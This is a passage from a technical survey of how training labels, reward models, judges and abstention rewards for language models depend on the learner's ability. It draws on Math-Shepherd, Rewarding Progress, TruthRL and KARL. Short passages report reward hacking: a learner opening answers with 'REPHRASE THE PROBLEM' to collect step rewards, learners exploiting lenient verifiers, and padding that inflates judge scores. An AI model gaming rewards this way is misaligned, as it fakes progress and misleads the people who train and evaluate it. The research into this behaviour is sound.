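Rewarding the least bad answer, as participants did with the bad dog, isn't necessarily a mistake on fresh samples. If every group fell below CoRPO's floor, the baseline would be constant, and the expected update would point in the same direction as with a group mean. The floor can still matter in practice because training takes large steps based on a few samples. If four sampled answers are all wrong, making them all less likely leaves the learner freer to try something else than making the best one more likely would.

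### When to stop imitating a stored response

Imitation helps most when the learner can't yet produce a good response itself. If it solves a problem 5 percent of the time, a group of eight attempts will contain no correct answer about 66 percent of the time, and the group will then give GRPO no training signal. The learner can imitate a stored solution instead, but it should stop once it can produce a better one itself.

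*Self-Imitation Learning* (2018) has a simple rule for this. The learner keeps a record of its past actions and the rewards that followed, and imitates an action only if its reward was higher than the learner now expects to get. *Self-Imitation Learning from Demonstrations* (2022) writes the weight on each stored action as

weight = max( R − V, 0 )

where R is the total reward that followed the action and V is the learner's current estimate of what it would achieve from the same point.

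If the stored density answer scores 0.6, its weight is 0.24 when the learner expects 0.36, 0.1 when it expects 0.5, and zero when it expects 0.6 or more. Above 0.6, a full advantage would be negative and make the answer less likely. This rule ignores the answer instead, which avoids an open-ended push toward unknown responses, but the learner then gains nothing from moving away from the answer. The rule depends on a good estimate of V, and a single lucky reward can make a poor action look worth copying.

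The Q-filter, from work on robots that learn from demonstrations, compares actions instead of past rewards. A learned critic estimates the value of the demonstrated action and of the action the learner would take in the same situation. The learner imitates the demonstration only if the critic rates it higher. This is close to the comparison that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' argument implies, though a critic that overrates the learner's actions will end imitation too soon.

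ReST (Reinforced Self-Training) samples a batch of responses from a language model, scores them, and fine-tunes the model on those above a threshold. The threshold rises over successive rounds of fine-tuning. The density answer would pass a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 0.7. The rising threshold tracks the model's progress only if the trainer sets the schedule well. If the model improves faster than expected, it will still train on responses below its current average.

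Lv and colleagues use the learner's success rate more directly. In their method, Hybrid Post-Training, the learner attempts each problem several times. It imitates a stored solution if it does poorly, and learns from its own attempts by reinforcement learning if it does well enough. The same solution can therefore be a training target for a weak model but go unused by a strong one. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 7 points higher with this method than with the best method they compared it to. The method also helped Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B.

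*Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* (2025) makes the transition gradual. The learner completes a stored solution from its beginning, and training compares the result with the learner's unaided attempts at the same problem. If the completed solution scores higher, training makes both the stored beginning and the learner's completion more likely. This help raised scores throughout training, but by a shrinking amount, so the learner relied less on the demonstrations as it improved.

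Success rates measure whether the learner can solve a problem, not whether its solution is better than the stored one. A learner that reaches the right answer by a long and confusing route may stop imitating a short, clear solution that it could still learn from. A low success rate also doesn't guarantee that the stored solution is good, so these methods still need demonstrations that somebody has checked.

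## When another model's strength sets the label

Trainers often take their labels from a model other than the learner. That model may finish a half-written solution, write the answer the learner has to beat, or judge the result. In each role, using a stronger or weaker model can change which of the learner's responses count as good, even when the responses stay the same.

### Labels for single steps

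Checking the final answer to a mathematics problem gives one verdict on the whole solution. A process reward model scores each step separately, but it needs labeled steps to train on, and paying people to label them is expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used a language model instead. Given a solution up to and including a step, this finishing model completes it several times. The step's soft label is the share of attempts that reach the correct answer. Its hard label is 1 if at least one attempt does, and 0 otherwise.

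Suppose a weak finishing model solves a problem 20 percent of the time before a step and 60 percent of the time after it. The step's soft label is the success rate after it, 0.6. A strong finishing model that succeeds 95 percent of the time both before and after the step would give it a label of 0.95, even though the step didn't help. If the label were the change in the success rate, it would be 0.4 with the weak model and 0 with the strong one.

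Hard labels depend on the finishing model too. Wang, Li and colleagues trained on these, using eight attempts per step by Llemma-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of a positive label is

1 − (1 − p)^8

If the finishing model has only a 5 percent chance of success after a correct step in a hard problem, that step has a 66 percent chance of getting a negative label. If the model corrects a wrong step 30 percent of the time, that step has a 94 percent chance of getting a positive label. *SCAN* (2025) calls these errors under-estimation and over-estimation, and relates them to how often the finishing model can solve the question by itself. According to *Beyond the First Error* (2025), these corrections are a bigger problem with models that reflect on their work and correct it. Using a stronger finishing model should therefore give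 fewer correct steps negative labels, but it may also give more wrong steps positive labels.

Wang, Li and colleagues labeled 160 steps by hand to test the method. With Llama-2-70B as the finishing model and four attempts per step, the hard labels were right 86 percent of the time. More attempts made them less accurate, apparently because wrong steps had more chances to lead to a right answer. Larger finishing models gave soft labels closer to the human ones. But the labels were much worse when the finishing model had not seen the questions in training, so some of the accuracy probably came from familiarity with the problems.

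Later work mostly treats the finishing model's influence as noise. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) explicitly writes the label as a function of that model. *GenPRM* (2025) varies the number of attempts according to the model's estimated success rate on the problem. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, going from 8 attempts to 64 would cut the risk of rejecting a correct step from 66 to about 4 percent, but it would also give wrong steps more chances to pass. Even with only eight attempts per step, *Beyond the First Error* needed about 23,000 hours of computation on A100 chips to cover nearly a million steps.

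The label's purpose determines whether the dependence is an error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a step as wrong if its conclusion is false or doesn't follow from what came before. That definition involves no finishing model, so if two finishing models give a step different hard labels, one of the labels must be wrong. A trainer may instead want to know how much a step helps a model of a certain ability. Two finishing models can then give different labels that are both right.

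### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, want labels of this relative kind. They define progress as

progress = success rate after the step − success rate before the step

with both rates measured on a finishing model, which they call the prover. This is the step's advantage, except that it uses the finishing model's chances instead of the learner's. They add it to the usual signal:

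reward for a step = learner's success rate after the step + α · progress

The trainer chooses α. A separate model learns to predict progress, so the finishing model doesn't have to complete solutions throughout the learner's training.

The learner is a poor choice of finishing model for reinforcement learning, because training on outcomes already uses the learner's advantages, so adding them again gives no new information. Progress is close to zero when the finishing model is very weak or very strong, because a very weak model fails and a very strong one succeeds both before and after most steps. In a toy task of producing a hidden sequence of numbers, the learner started at a strength setting of 5, and only finishing models with settings from 8 to 15 helped.

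Rewarding the success rate itself, as *Math-Shepherd*'s soft labels would, can reward steps that achieve nothing. When Setlur and colleagues did this with strong finishing models, the learner began its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A strong model is very likely to succeed after such a step, so the step earned a high reward even though its progress, meaning the change in success rate, would have been about zero.

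Setlur and colleagues also derive a condition for a good finishing model. Let A_f be a step's advantage under the finishing model and A_l its advantage under the learner, with averages taken over the steps the learner would choose. According to their theorem, one small update improves the learner by at least an amount proportional to

variance of A_f + average of ( A_f · A_l )

The variance is large when the finishing model separates the learner's steps clearly. The other term is positive when the two models tend to agree on which steps are better, and negative when they disagree. (The last lines of the proof print a minus sign between the terms, but the preceding line and the explanation both call for a plus.)

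This is a useful guide but not a guarantee. Suppose the learner chooses equally often between two steps, and succeeds 10 percent of the time after step A and 6 percent after step B. Its advantages are +0.02 and −0.02. If the finishing model succeeds 60 percent of the time after A and 20 percent after B, its advantages are +0.2 and −0.2, so the variance is 0.04 and the agreement term is 0.004. If the finishing model's two success rates are swapped, the agreement term becomes −0.004 and the formula gives 0.036, which is still positive. But with α at 1, the update moves the learner towards B, even though the learner succeeds less often after B.

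The proof seems to reverse a sign before it reaches the variance term. Working out the effect of a small update on this one choice directly gives

average of A_l² + average of ( A_f · A_l )

With the helpful finishing model, this is 0.0004 + 0.004, eleven times the improvement from the learner's own advantages alone. With the unhelpful one, it is negative. A finishing model that separates steps clearly is therefore useful if it ranks them in the same order as the learner's own results, because it then magnifies a difference that those results barely show. Over many updates, it might also help by leading the learner to partial solutions that the learner later learns to finish.

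A convenient way to get such a model is to give the learner K attempts and count a success if any is correct. If the learner succeeds with probability p, this best-of-K version succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. The table shows the result for two steps, one after which the learner succeeds 10 percent of the time and one after which it succeeds 30 percent of the time.

| Attempts | Success after worse step | Success after better step | Gap |
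|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| 2 | 19% | 51% | 32 points |
| 4 | 34% | 76% | 42 points |
| 32 | 97% | over 99.9% | 3 points |

The experiments followed this pattern. Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on the MATH problems. They used progress to guide a search that extends several partial solutions at once and keeps the most promising. For the 2B learner, the best-of-4 version was a better finishing model than best-of-2 or best-of-32. Search with progress was over 8 percent more accurate than picking among complete solutions with an outcome reward model. It also needed less computation for the same accuracy, but the paper gives two ranges for the saving, 1.5 to 5 times in the abstract and 5 to 10 times in the results section.

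When the three models served as finishing models for one another, the 9B model was best for the 2B learner and the 27B model was best for the 9B learner. For the 27B learner, the 9B model did better than the 27B model itself. This shows that a weaker finishing model can help a stronger learner, but the comparison included no model stronger than the 27B learner. The 9B model may have done better partly because it differed from the learner.

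In reinforcement learning, adding progress scores raised the accuracy of the 2B and 9B learners by 11 and 15 percent, over 7 percent more than training on outcomes alone. The 2B model was the best finishing model for both. The learners overtook their finishing models within a few updates, yet the fixed progress scores kept helping. Setlur and colleagues expect that updating the finishing model during training would help more, but they didn't test this.

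### The answer to beat

A trainer can also score the learner's response against an answer from a fixed comparison model. If a reward model scores both, the reward may be the response's score minus the comparison answer's score. This subtracts the same number from the score of every response to a given prompt. The subtraction leaves the expected update on fresh samples unchanged, and in GRPO the group mean cancels it completely, so the comparison model's strength doesn't matter.

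The other model's strength matters a lot when the reward is a win or a loss. Suppose two of the learner's responses have Bradley-Terry scores of 1 and 2. The table shows how often each would beat comparison answers of different quality.

| Comparison answer's score | Response scoring 1 wins | Response scoring 2 wins | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.4 points |
| 1.5 | 37.8% | 62.2% | 24.5 points |
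| 7 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.4 points |

Against the weakest comparison answer, a group of four responses of each kind would win all eight comparisons about 96 percent of the time, which would leave GRPO no difference in reward to learn from. A trainer could use the judge's estimated probability of a win instead of its verdict. GRPO would then enlarge the small gap between the two kinds when it divides by the group's standard deviation, but it would enlarge the judge's random errors just as much.

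The ice answers work the same way. The density and lattice answers both win if the comparison model gives the cold answer, while the cold and density answers both lose if it gives the lattice answer. For a learner that gives all three, a comparison answer of medium quality separates the best from the worst, but separating every pair takes other comparisons.

In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in benchmarks. Their "anchor" is a comparison model, not a constraint in a training objective. They had judges compare every pair of 22 models on 750 prompts from Arena-Hard, then checked how well a ranking based on a single comparison model matched the ranking from all the pairs.

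With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the rank correlation was 0.957 when the comparison model was Gemma 3 27B, from the middle of the ranking. It was only 0.818 with o3, the strongest model, and 0.827 with Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those wins gave no information about how the others ranked.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also counted how often two models got different verdicts against the same comparison model. The verdicts differed in 45 percent of cases with o3 as the comparison model and 61 percent with o3 Mini, the most informative choice. Reliably detecting that one model wins 55 percent of the cases where the verdicts differ would take 617 such cases. Collecting that many would require about 1,370 prompts with o3 or 1,010 with o3 Mini, both more than the benchmark contains.

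The comparison model mattered at least as much as the judge. Changing from the worst comparison model to the best raised the correlation with human rankings by 0.18 to 0.31 across five judges. Changing from the worst judge to the best, with all pairs compared, raised it by 0.18. Ten prompts were enough to identify the strongest and weakest models as uninformative comparison models.

These experiments rank finished models and don't train any. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues note that the best comparison model has to be stronger when the models being compared are stronger, and a learner keeps getting stronger during training. The learner's samples also come from one model, so they probably differ less than the answers of 22 models, and a badly matched comparison model could hide even more of the differences. A trainer could periodically replace the comparison model with a recent copy of the learner.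 A win would then mean that a response is better than the learner's recent answers, which may themselves be poor.

### Rubrics that change with the learner

A rubric, a list of requirements that a judge checks, can become too easy in the same way. "Mentions that ice is less dense than water" separates the density answer from the cold answer. Once every response from the learner meets this requirement, it no longer affects training. Adding "explains why ice is less dense" separates the lattice answer from the density answer and gives the learner something to improve.

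Revising the rubric changes which responses earn a reward without changing what makes an explanation good. Scores from before and after the revision also aren't comparable, so a drop may reflect only a harder rubric. To measure progress, the trainer needs to keep a fixed set of requirements for testing.

Whoever revises the rubric, whether a person or a model, must also identify what the learner's current answers lack. A model with no knowledge of the structure of ice would struggle to write the second requirement, and might require more detail or examples instead. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) warns about a related problem. Rewards based only on whether a response includes enough of the right material encourage padding, so they also need a term that penalises irrelevant material.

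### Reward models that suit different learners

A reward model can rank responses correctly and still be ineffective for training a particular learner. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that reinforcement learning from human feedback is slow when reward variance is low, meaning that the learner's usual responses all get nearly the same score. The objective is then almost flat around the learner's current parameters, so each update gains little. This slows improvement in both the reward model's scores and the true quality they are meant to measure.

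The variance depends on which answers the learner gives. Suppose a weak learner gives the cold, density and lattice answers with probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and a strong learner with probabilities 0.01, 0.50 and 0.49. Two reward models score the answers as follows.

| Reward model | Cold | Density | Lattice | Variance for weak learner | Variance for strong learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
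| A | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| B | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

Both models rank all three answers correctly, so a test of ranking accuracy would give them the same result. But model A mainly separates the cold answer from the density answer, which is the difference the weak learner needs to learn, while model B mainly separates the density answer from the lattice answer, which is more useful to the strong learner. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that different reward models work better for different learners, and concludes that benchmarks which ignore the learner are limited. High variance speeds up learning whether or not the scores are right, so wrong scores with high variance make the learner get worse faster.

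A learner can also outgrow its reward model. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with rewards for each step, which raised its accuracy on MATH from 28.6 to 33.0 percent. Rewards based on outcomes raised it to 31.3 percent. They also used their process reward model to pick the best of 256 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. Before the step-by-step training, the reward model picked correct solutions to 37.3 percent of the problems, while a majority vote among the 256 answers got 35.1 percent right. After the training, the reward model got 41.1 percent and the vote got 42.3 percent. They suggest that the reward model was no longer good enough to supervise the improved learner. On the easier GSM8K problems, it still beat the vote by one point.

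The reward model may have fallen behind because the new solutions looked unfamiliar or because their mistakes were harder to detect. Wang, Li and colleagues found signs of both problems elsewhere. A reward model trained on human labels for GPT-4's solutions did worse on Llama's solutions than one trained on the researchers' automatic labels. They attribute this partly to the difference between the two models' solutions, though their dataset was also four times larger. When a 7B reward model chose among a 70B model's solutions, the results were worse than a majority vote.

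### Judges that cannot tell

A judge that doesn't know the answer can mislabel a response for every learner. A reference answer gives the judge something to check the response against. *RAVEL* (2026) tested a judge on pairs of texts that people had already rated. On the task of writing a complete text, the judge's preferences matched the human ones 92 percent of the time with a rubric and a reference text. Agreement fell to 72 percent without the rubric and to 56 percent without the reference, not far above what guessing would achieve if there were no ties. On three smaller writing tasks, removing the reference lowered agreement by 16 to 26 points.

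A reference can help a judge assess work it couldn't judge alone, but the labels then depend on whoever wrote the reference. *RAVEL* compares high-quality references with none at all, so it doesn't measure the effect of bad ones. If a reference says that ice floats because it is cold, a judge that follows it will reject the correct lattice answer. A judge that relies on its own knowledge instead may get this case right, but will make mistakes when the reference is correct and its own knowledge is not. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) studies failures that come from the judge's own knowledge, and treats following the reference as the ideal.

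A stronger model trained on a weaker model's noisy labels can sometimes learn the general pattern without copying all the errors. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this with reward models in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They trained a small model, the weak teacher, on half of a preference dataset with the original labels. The teacher then labeled the other half, and they trained an 8-billion-parameter student on those labels. They did this with Llama and Qwen models on six datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness.

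Students trained with the plain version of this method beat the weak teacher on their own dataset in 9 of 12 cases. They also beat it in 22 of 24 tests on other datasets covering the same quality, though some of the margins were tiny. But on new datasets, their accuracy was 6.37 points below that of a student trained on the original labels, compared with an average gap of 1.01 points on their own dataset.

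Le and colleagues attribute only 1.15 points of that larger gap to weak labels. The other 5.2 points or so would remain even with the first dataset's original labels, so a perfect teacher would have helped the student relatively little on unfamiliar data. The datasets differ in prompts, response styles and labelers' standards, and the experiment can't show how much each contributes to the remaining gap.

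Le and colleagues' remedy penalises the student when its internal representations of a response move too far from those of a frozen copy. This reduced the gap on new datasets to 5.45 points, of which they attribute only 0.23 to weak labels. But a Qwen student trained this way on one helpfulness dataset scored 2.61 points below its weak teacher on another, whereas the plain method had roughly matched the teacher. Keeping a student's representations close to their state before training can't teach it a standard that is missing from both its earlier training and the new labels.

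### Relative labels and wrong labels

To find out which kind of problem a label has, a trainer can keep the response fixed and change one model at a time. If a perfect judge would label the response differently for a different learner, the label is relative. The density answer's label is relative in this way when it serves as an instruction about what to write more often. If a better judge would change the label for the same learner, the original label was wrong, as when a judge prefers the cold answer to the density answer.

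As the learner changes, the trainer has to update relative labels, either by measuring the learner's performance again or by choosing a finishing model or comparison model closer to its present level. To fix wrong labels, the trainer needs a better judge, a reliable reference answer, or human review. Using the remedy for one problem on the other can do harm. A much stronger finishing model would reject fewer correct steps, but if it succeeds 95 percent of the time before and after each step, its success rate doesn't show whether the step made progress. Replacing the comparison model with a recent copy of the learner keeps wins and losses balanced, but doesn't help a judge that can't tell which answer is correct.

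When a better judge isn't available, it still helps to know how often the present one is wrong. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds a judge's true-positive and false-positive rates into its estimate of a model's quality. In the simplest case, if q is the share of responses that are really good, then

share the judge approves = true-positive rate · q + false-positive rate · (1 − q)

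If a judge approves 90 percent of good responses and 30 percent of bad ones, and it approves 60 percent overall, then half of the responses it judged are good. This calculation corrects the overall approval rate, but it doesn't identify which approved responses are bad.

For training, the pattern of errors matters more than their number. If this judge's errors are random, with the same rates for every kind of response, a good response earns an average reward of 0.9 and a bad one 0.3. The updates still point in the right direction on average, and the signal is 60 percent as strong as a perfect judge's. But if the judge approves long, padded answers more often than others, training can raise the reward by making answers longer. The judge's error rate then rises as the learner produces more of the answers the judge gets wrong.

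*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* found a similar asymmetry in models that check reasoning. Learners exploited verifiers that were too generous, while verifiers that were too strict only weakened the training signal. The paper recommends testing a verifier's errors on probe cases before training against it, and preferring a strict verifier to a generous one when neither is accurate. In its experiments, the verifier's errors in selecting responses predicted the outcome of training, but the accuracy of its rewards did not. The evidence comes from one family of tasks and a 4-billion-parameter learner, and many conditions had only one training run.

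## True answers and admissions of ignorance

A correct answer can be a bad training target even when the judge grades it correctly. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the DeepSeek-V3 chatbot for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Confident, plausible falsehoods like these are called hallucinations.

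Suppose a trainer fine-tunes two models to answer a question about a stranger's birthday with the true date. A model that already knows the date gets practice in giving it. A model that doesn't know it may memorise this one date, but it may also learn to answer any question about a stranger's birthday with a date, and invent one for the next stranger. The true date is the best possible response from either model, but only the first has any basis for giving it, so "I don't know" is the right response for the second model and a failure for the first.

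### What a guess is worth

Suppose a correct answer scores +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. If the learner would be right with probability p, a guess is worth on average

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Abstaining scores 0. When the learner has a 30 percent chance of being right, a guess is worth −0.4 on average, so abstaining is better. If training raises that chance to 80 percent, a guess is worth +0.6 and abstaining becomes the worse choice.

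For every learner, a correct answer is better than an abstention, and an abstention is better than a wrong answer. But a learner can only choose whether to guess, not whether the guess is correct, and the value of guessing depends on the learner's knowledge.

Kalai and colleagues generalise the rule by letting the test-setter pick a confidence threshold t, with a wrong answer losing t/(1 − t) points. A guess then has a higher expected score than an abstention exactly when p, the probability that the guess is correct, is above t.

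| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Guess at 30% | Guess at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

(The paper gives the cost at 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

The first row is ordinary exam marking, where any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined use this marking, so developers who tune models for high benchmark scores are rewarding guesses. Kalai and colleagues argue this from incentives and didn't train any models to test it.

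### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model imitates true answers that it didn't know. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on short factual questions built from Wikidata.

They first had to find out what the model knew, so they asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's greedy answer (made by choosing the most probable token at each step) and 16 random samples, for a total of 170 answers per question.

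| Category | Correct answers from the model | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Every greedy answer | 24% |
| Maybe known | Some greedy answers | 23% |
| Weakly known | No greedy answer, but some random samples | 17% |
| Unknown | None | 36% |

For example, the model sometimes answered Belmopan and sometimes Punta Gorda, the correct answer, when asked for the capital of Toledo District, so that fact was "maybe known".

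Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at the best validation score, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, removing the unknown facts made almost no difference. After 50 passes, the model had memorised everything, and the unknown facts clearly reduced its accuracy on new questions. When half the dataset was unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0 percent at the early stop to 38.8 percent.

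Training only on unknown facts made the model worse at recalling facts it had known well. It answered 95.6 percent of the highly known test questions correctly at the early stop, but only 55.8 percent after 50 passes through the training data. Accuracy also fell on question types absent from that data.

The model apparently gained most from training on facts it could recall only some of the time. Training on these "maybe known" facts gave an overall accuracy of 43.6 percent, compared with 40.5 percent for highly known facts.

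These results come from one model and very short answers. Gekhman and colleagues also measured hallucination by the drop in accuracy, which ordinary forgetting would cause too. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that after a model learns new facts, the names in those facts become more probable even in irrelevant contexts, which points more specifically to the model inventing answers.

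In a final experiment, Gekhman and colleagues used "I don't know" as the training answer for the half of the questions that the model didn't know. When training stopped early, the model answered 58.7 percent of the test questions and got 61.8 percent of those right. It therefore answered about 36 percent of all test questions correctly, down from 43.0 percent with the original training answers. But its average score rose from −0.14 to +0.14 per question, counting +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Training past the early stop also no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model answered.

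### Labels from the learner's own answers

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) makes each training label depend on the model being trained. The model answers each question once, and the label is the true answer followed by "I am sure" if the model was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. The same question can therefore be labelled "I am unsure" for a small model and "I am sure" for a larger one.

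This main version still trains the learner to write answers it didn't know, and only adds a warning. It may have avoided the harm Gekhman and colleagues found because training lasted a single pass. The trained models were usually better than ordinarily fine-tuned ones at assigning higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. On this measure, LLaMA-13B scored 68.9 on academic questions from familiar subjects, compared with 51.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. LLaMA-7B did worse than its ordinarily fine-tuned counterpart on one set of questions from unfamiliar subjects, scoring 74.6 against 78.1.

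Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) point out in *Alignment for Honesty* that people can define what counts as harmless, but the boundary between known and unknown usually depends on the model. They sampled ten answers from Llama-2-Chat-13B to each of 8,000 trivia questions. In the simplest version of their method, a question counted as known if at least one of the ten answers was correct, and the training target was a correct sample. Otherwise, the target was an apology for not being able to answer.

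Another version used all ten samples as training examples and replaced each wrong one with an admission of ignorance. For example, a question with three correct samples contributed three answers and seven admissions.

| Training | Declined when neither model was right | Declined when the original was right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 73.7% |
| One correct sample is enough | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
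| All ten samples | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

(The first two columns give how often the trained model declined to answer, first among questions that neither it nor the original model got right, then among questions the original got right.)

Under the first version, even a learner that is right one time in ten is trained to answer, although a guess at those odds has an expected score of −0.8. The second version should come closer to the break-even point of the +1, 0, −1 score. The model gives its most probable response in testing, so it should tend to answer when most of its samples were correct and to decline otherwise.

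Yang, Chern and colleagues also found signs that training on unfamiliar facts harmed this second model. They fine-tuned one version on the true answer to every question, including about a quarter that the model could hardly have known. On 1,000 questions that the original model answered perfectly, this version was right 87.7 percent of the time, while the versions trained to admit ignorance were right about 96 percent of the time.

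### How many attempts count as knowing?

*TIAR* (2026) describes the usual way to find the limits of a model's knowledge, which is to sample several answers to a question and mark it as unknown if none is correct. The result depends heavily on the number of samples. The table shows how often a question would count as known.

| Chance of being right | Value of a guess | Known, with 10 samples | Known, with 256 samples |
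|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.98 | 10% | 92% |
| 5% | −0.90 | 40% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | −0.40 | 97% | over 99.9% |

Taking more samples makes the estimate of the learner's success rate, p, more precise, but it also makes the "at least one correct" rule more lenient. Deciding whether the learner should answer requires comparing p with a threshold. Lucky guesses are a particular problem on multiple-choice tests, where a model that picks at random among four options has a 94 percent chance of at least one correct answer in ten samples.

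*REIN* (2026) acknowledges that its estimate depends on the current model, the number of samples and the sampling settings, and so can't establish whether the knowledge is missing from the model's parameters. A model may also know a fact but fail to recall it when the question is worded a certain way, which is why Gekhman and colleagues varied their prompts.

Consistency between a model's answers can stand in for a known correct answer. Zhang and colleagues tried this by labelling the half of the questions with the most varied answers as uncertain, and it generally worked at least as well as their main method. But this approach would label a misconception "I am sure" if the model repeated it ten times. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) instead bases its labels on the model's internal beliefs, aiming to reduce both needless refusals and hallucinations.

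Even an accurate label can go out of date during training. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. Its accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, rose from 38.7 to 56.3 percent. An "I don't know" label from before that training could now be wrong, because the model may have learned to answer the question. Giving the model a search tool would have a similar effect without changing its parameters.

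### One score for every learner

With a fixed scoring rule, the trainer doesn't have to rewrite the labels when the best response changes with p. The trainer gives +1, 0 or −1 according to what the learner did, and the learner finds out which choice scores best. The same rule applies to weak and strong models.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They used GRPO, which compares each response's reward with the average of its group. Suppose a group contains one abstention, two correct answers and five wrong ones. The mean reward is −0.375, so the abstention has an advantage of +0.375 before division by the standard deviation. If the model improves to five correct answers and two wrong ones, the mean becomes +0.375 and the abstention's advantage becomes −0.375, even though its reward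 is still 0.

Under Wei and colleagues' formula, a group discourages abstention only if its correct answers outnumber its wrong ones. They describe any group with at least one correct answer as discouraging it, but the first group above has two correct answers and still encourages abstention.

The next table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a question-answering benchmark, with retrieved documents in the prompt. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

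| Training | Correct | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 5.3 |
| Fine-tuning on true answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 1.4 |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" labels | 48.4% | 33.1% | 15.2 |
| Reward of +1 or −1 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 20.8 |
| Reward of +1, 0 or −1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 37.2 |

When the reward was either +1 or −1, an abstention received the same −1 as a wrong answer, and the model almost stopped abstaining. A three-way reward, which scores abstentions separately from wrong answers, lowered accuracy by 3.7 points but halved the errors. On a subset of hard questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with this reward abstained 84.5 percent of the time and was wrong on the rest.

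The evaluation in this comparison favored the three-way reward because it measured exactly what that reward encourages. The same problem affects a test of other rewards for abstaining. When Wei and colleagues raised the reward for abstaining to 0.5, so that guessing had a higher expected reward only above 75 percent confidence, the score fell from 37.2 to 34.7. But the evaluation still gave no credit for abstaining. With half a point for each abstention, the more cautious model would have scored about 51.6 and the other about 49.2. The best reward depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user, which is unrelated to the model's strength.

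Kalai and colleagues therefore suggest stating the confidence threshold in the prompt. A model that follows it could answer a trivia question when it is 50 percent confident but decline a medical question when it is 80 percent confident, if the medical prompt sets a higher threshold.

### Adding the learner's knowledge to the reward

Wei and colleagues also tried a reward that depends on whether the model can answer the question. Before training, they sampled 256 answers to each question. If none was correct, an abstention earned +1 and any other response −1. The remaining questions kept the ordinary three-way reward. Across four benchmarks, this lowered the average score from 25.6 to 23.2.

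They blame the fixed estimate of knowledge, which soon becomes outdated as the model trains. The reward makes this especially harmful because, as they describe it, a model that later finds the correct answer to an "unknown" question gets −1 for giving it. They didn't test this explanation by updating the estimate.

KARL, by Gao and colleagues, updates the reward for abstaining by checking each group of responses as training goes on. If any response is correct, correct answers earn +1, while wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is correct, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers earn −1.

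This removes the outdated labels but changes what the learner should do. If the other seven responses in a group of eight are all answers, each with a 30 percent chance of being right, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one is correct. An abstention is then worth about −0.84 on average, while a guess with the same 30 percent chance is worth −0.4. The reward therefore favours guessing, whereas the fixed score favours abstaining.

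The following results are for Natural Questions.

| Learner and training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fixed score | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | +23.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | +26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% | −21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed score | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | +6.8 |
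| Qwen2.5-7B, KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% | +2.1 |

Over four test sets and two learners, KARL scored higher than the fixed score in seven of eight comparisons. Qwen on Natural Questions is the exception. KARL got more than twice as many of those questions right but nearly five times as many wrong. (Gao and colleagues use a different measure, which penalises frequent abstention and favours KARL there by 51.3 to 26.0.)

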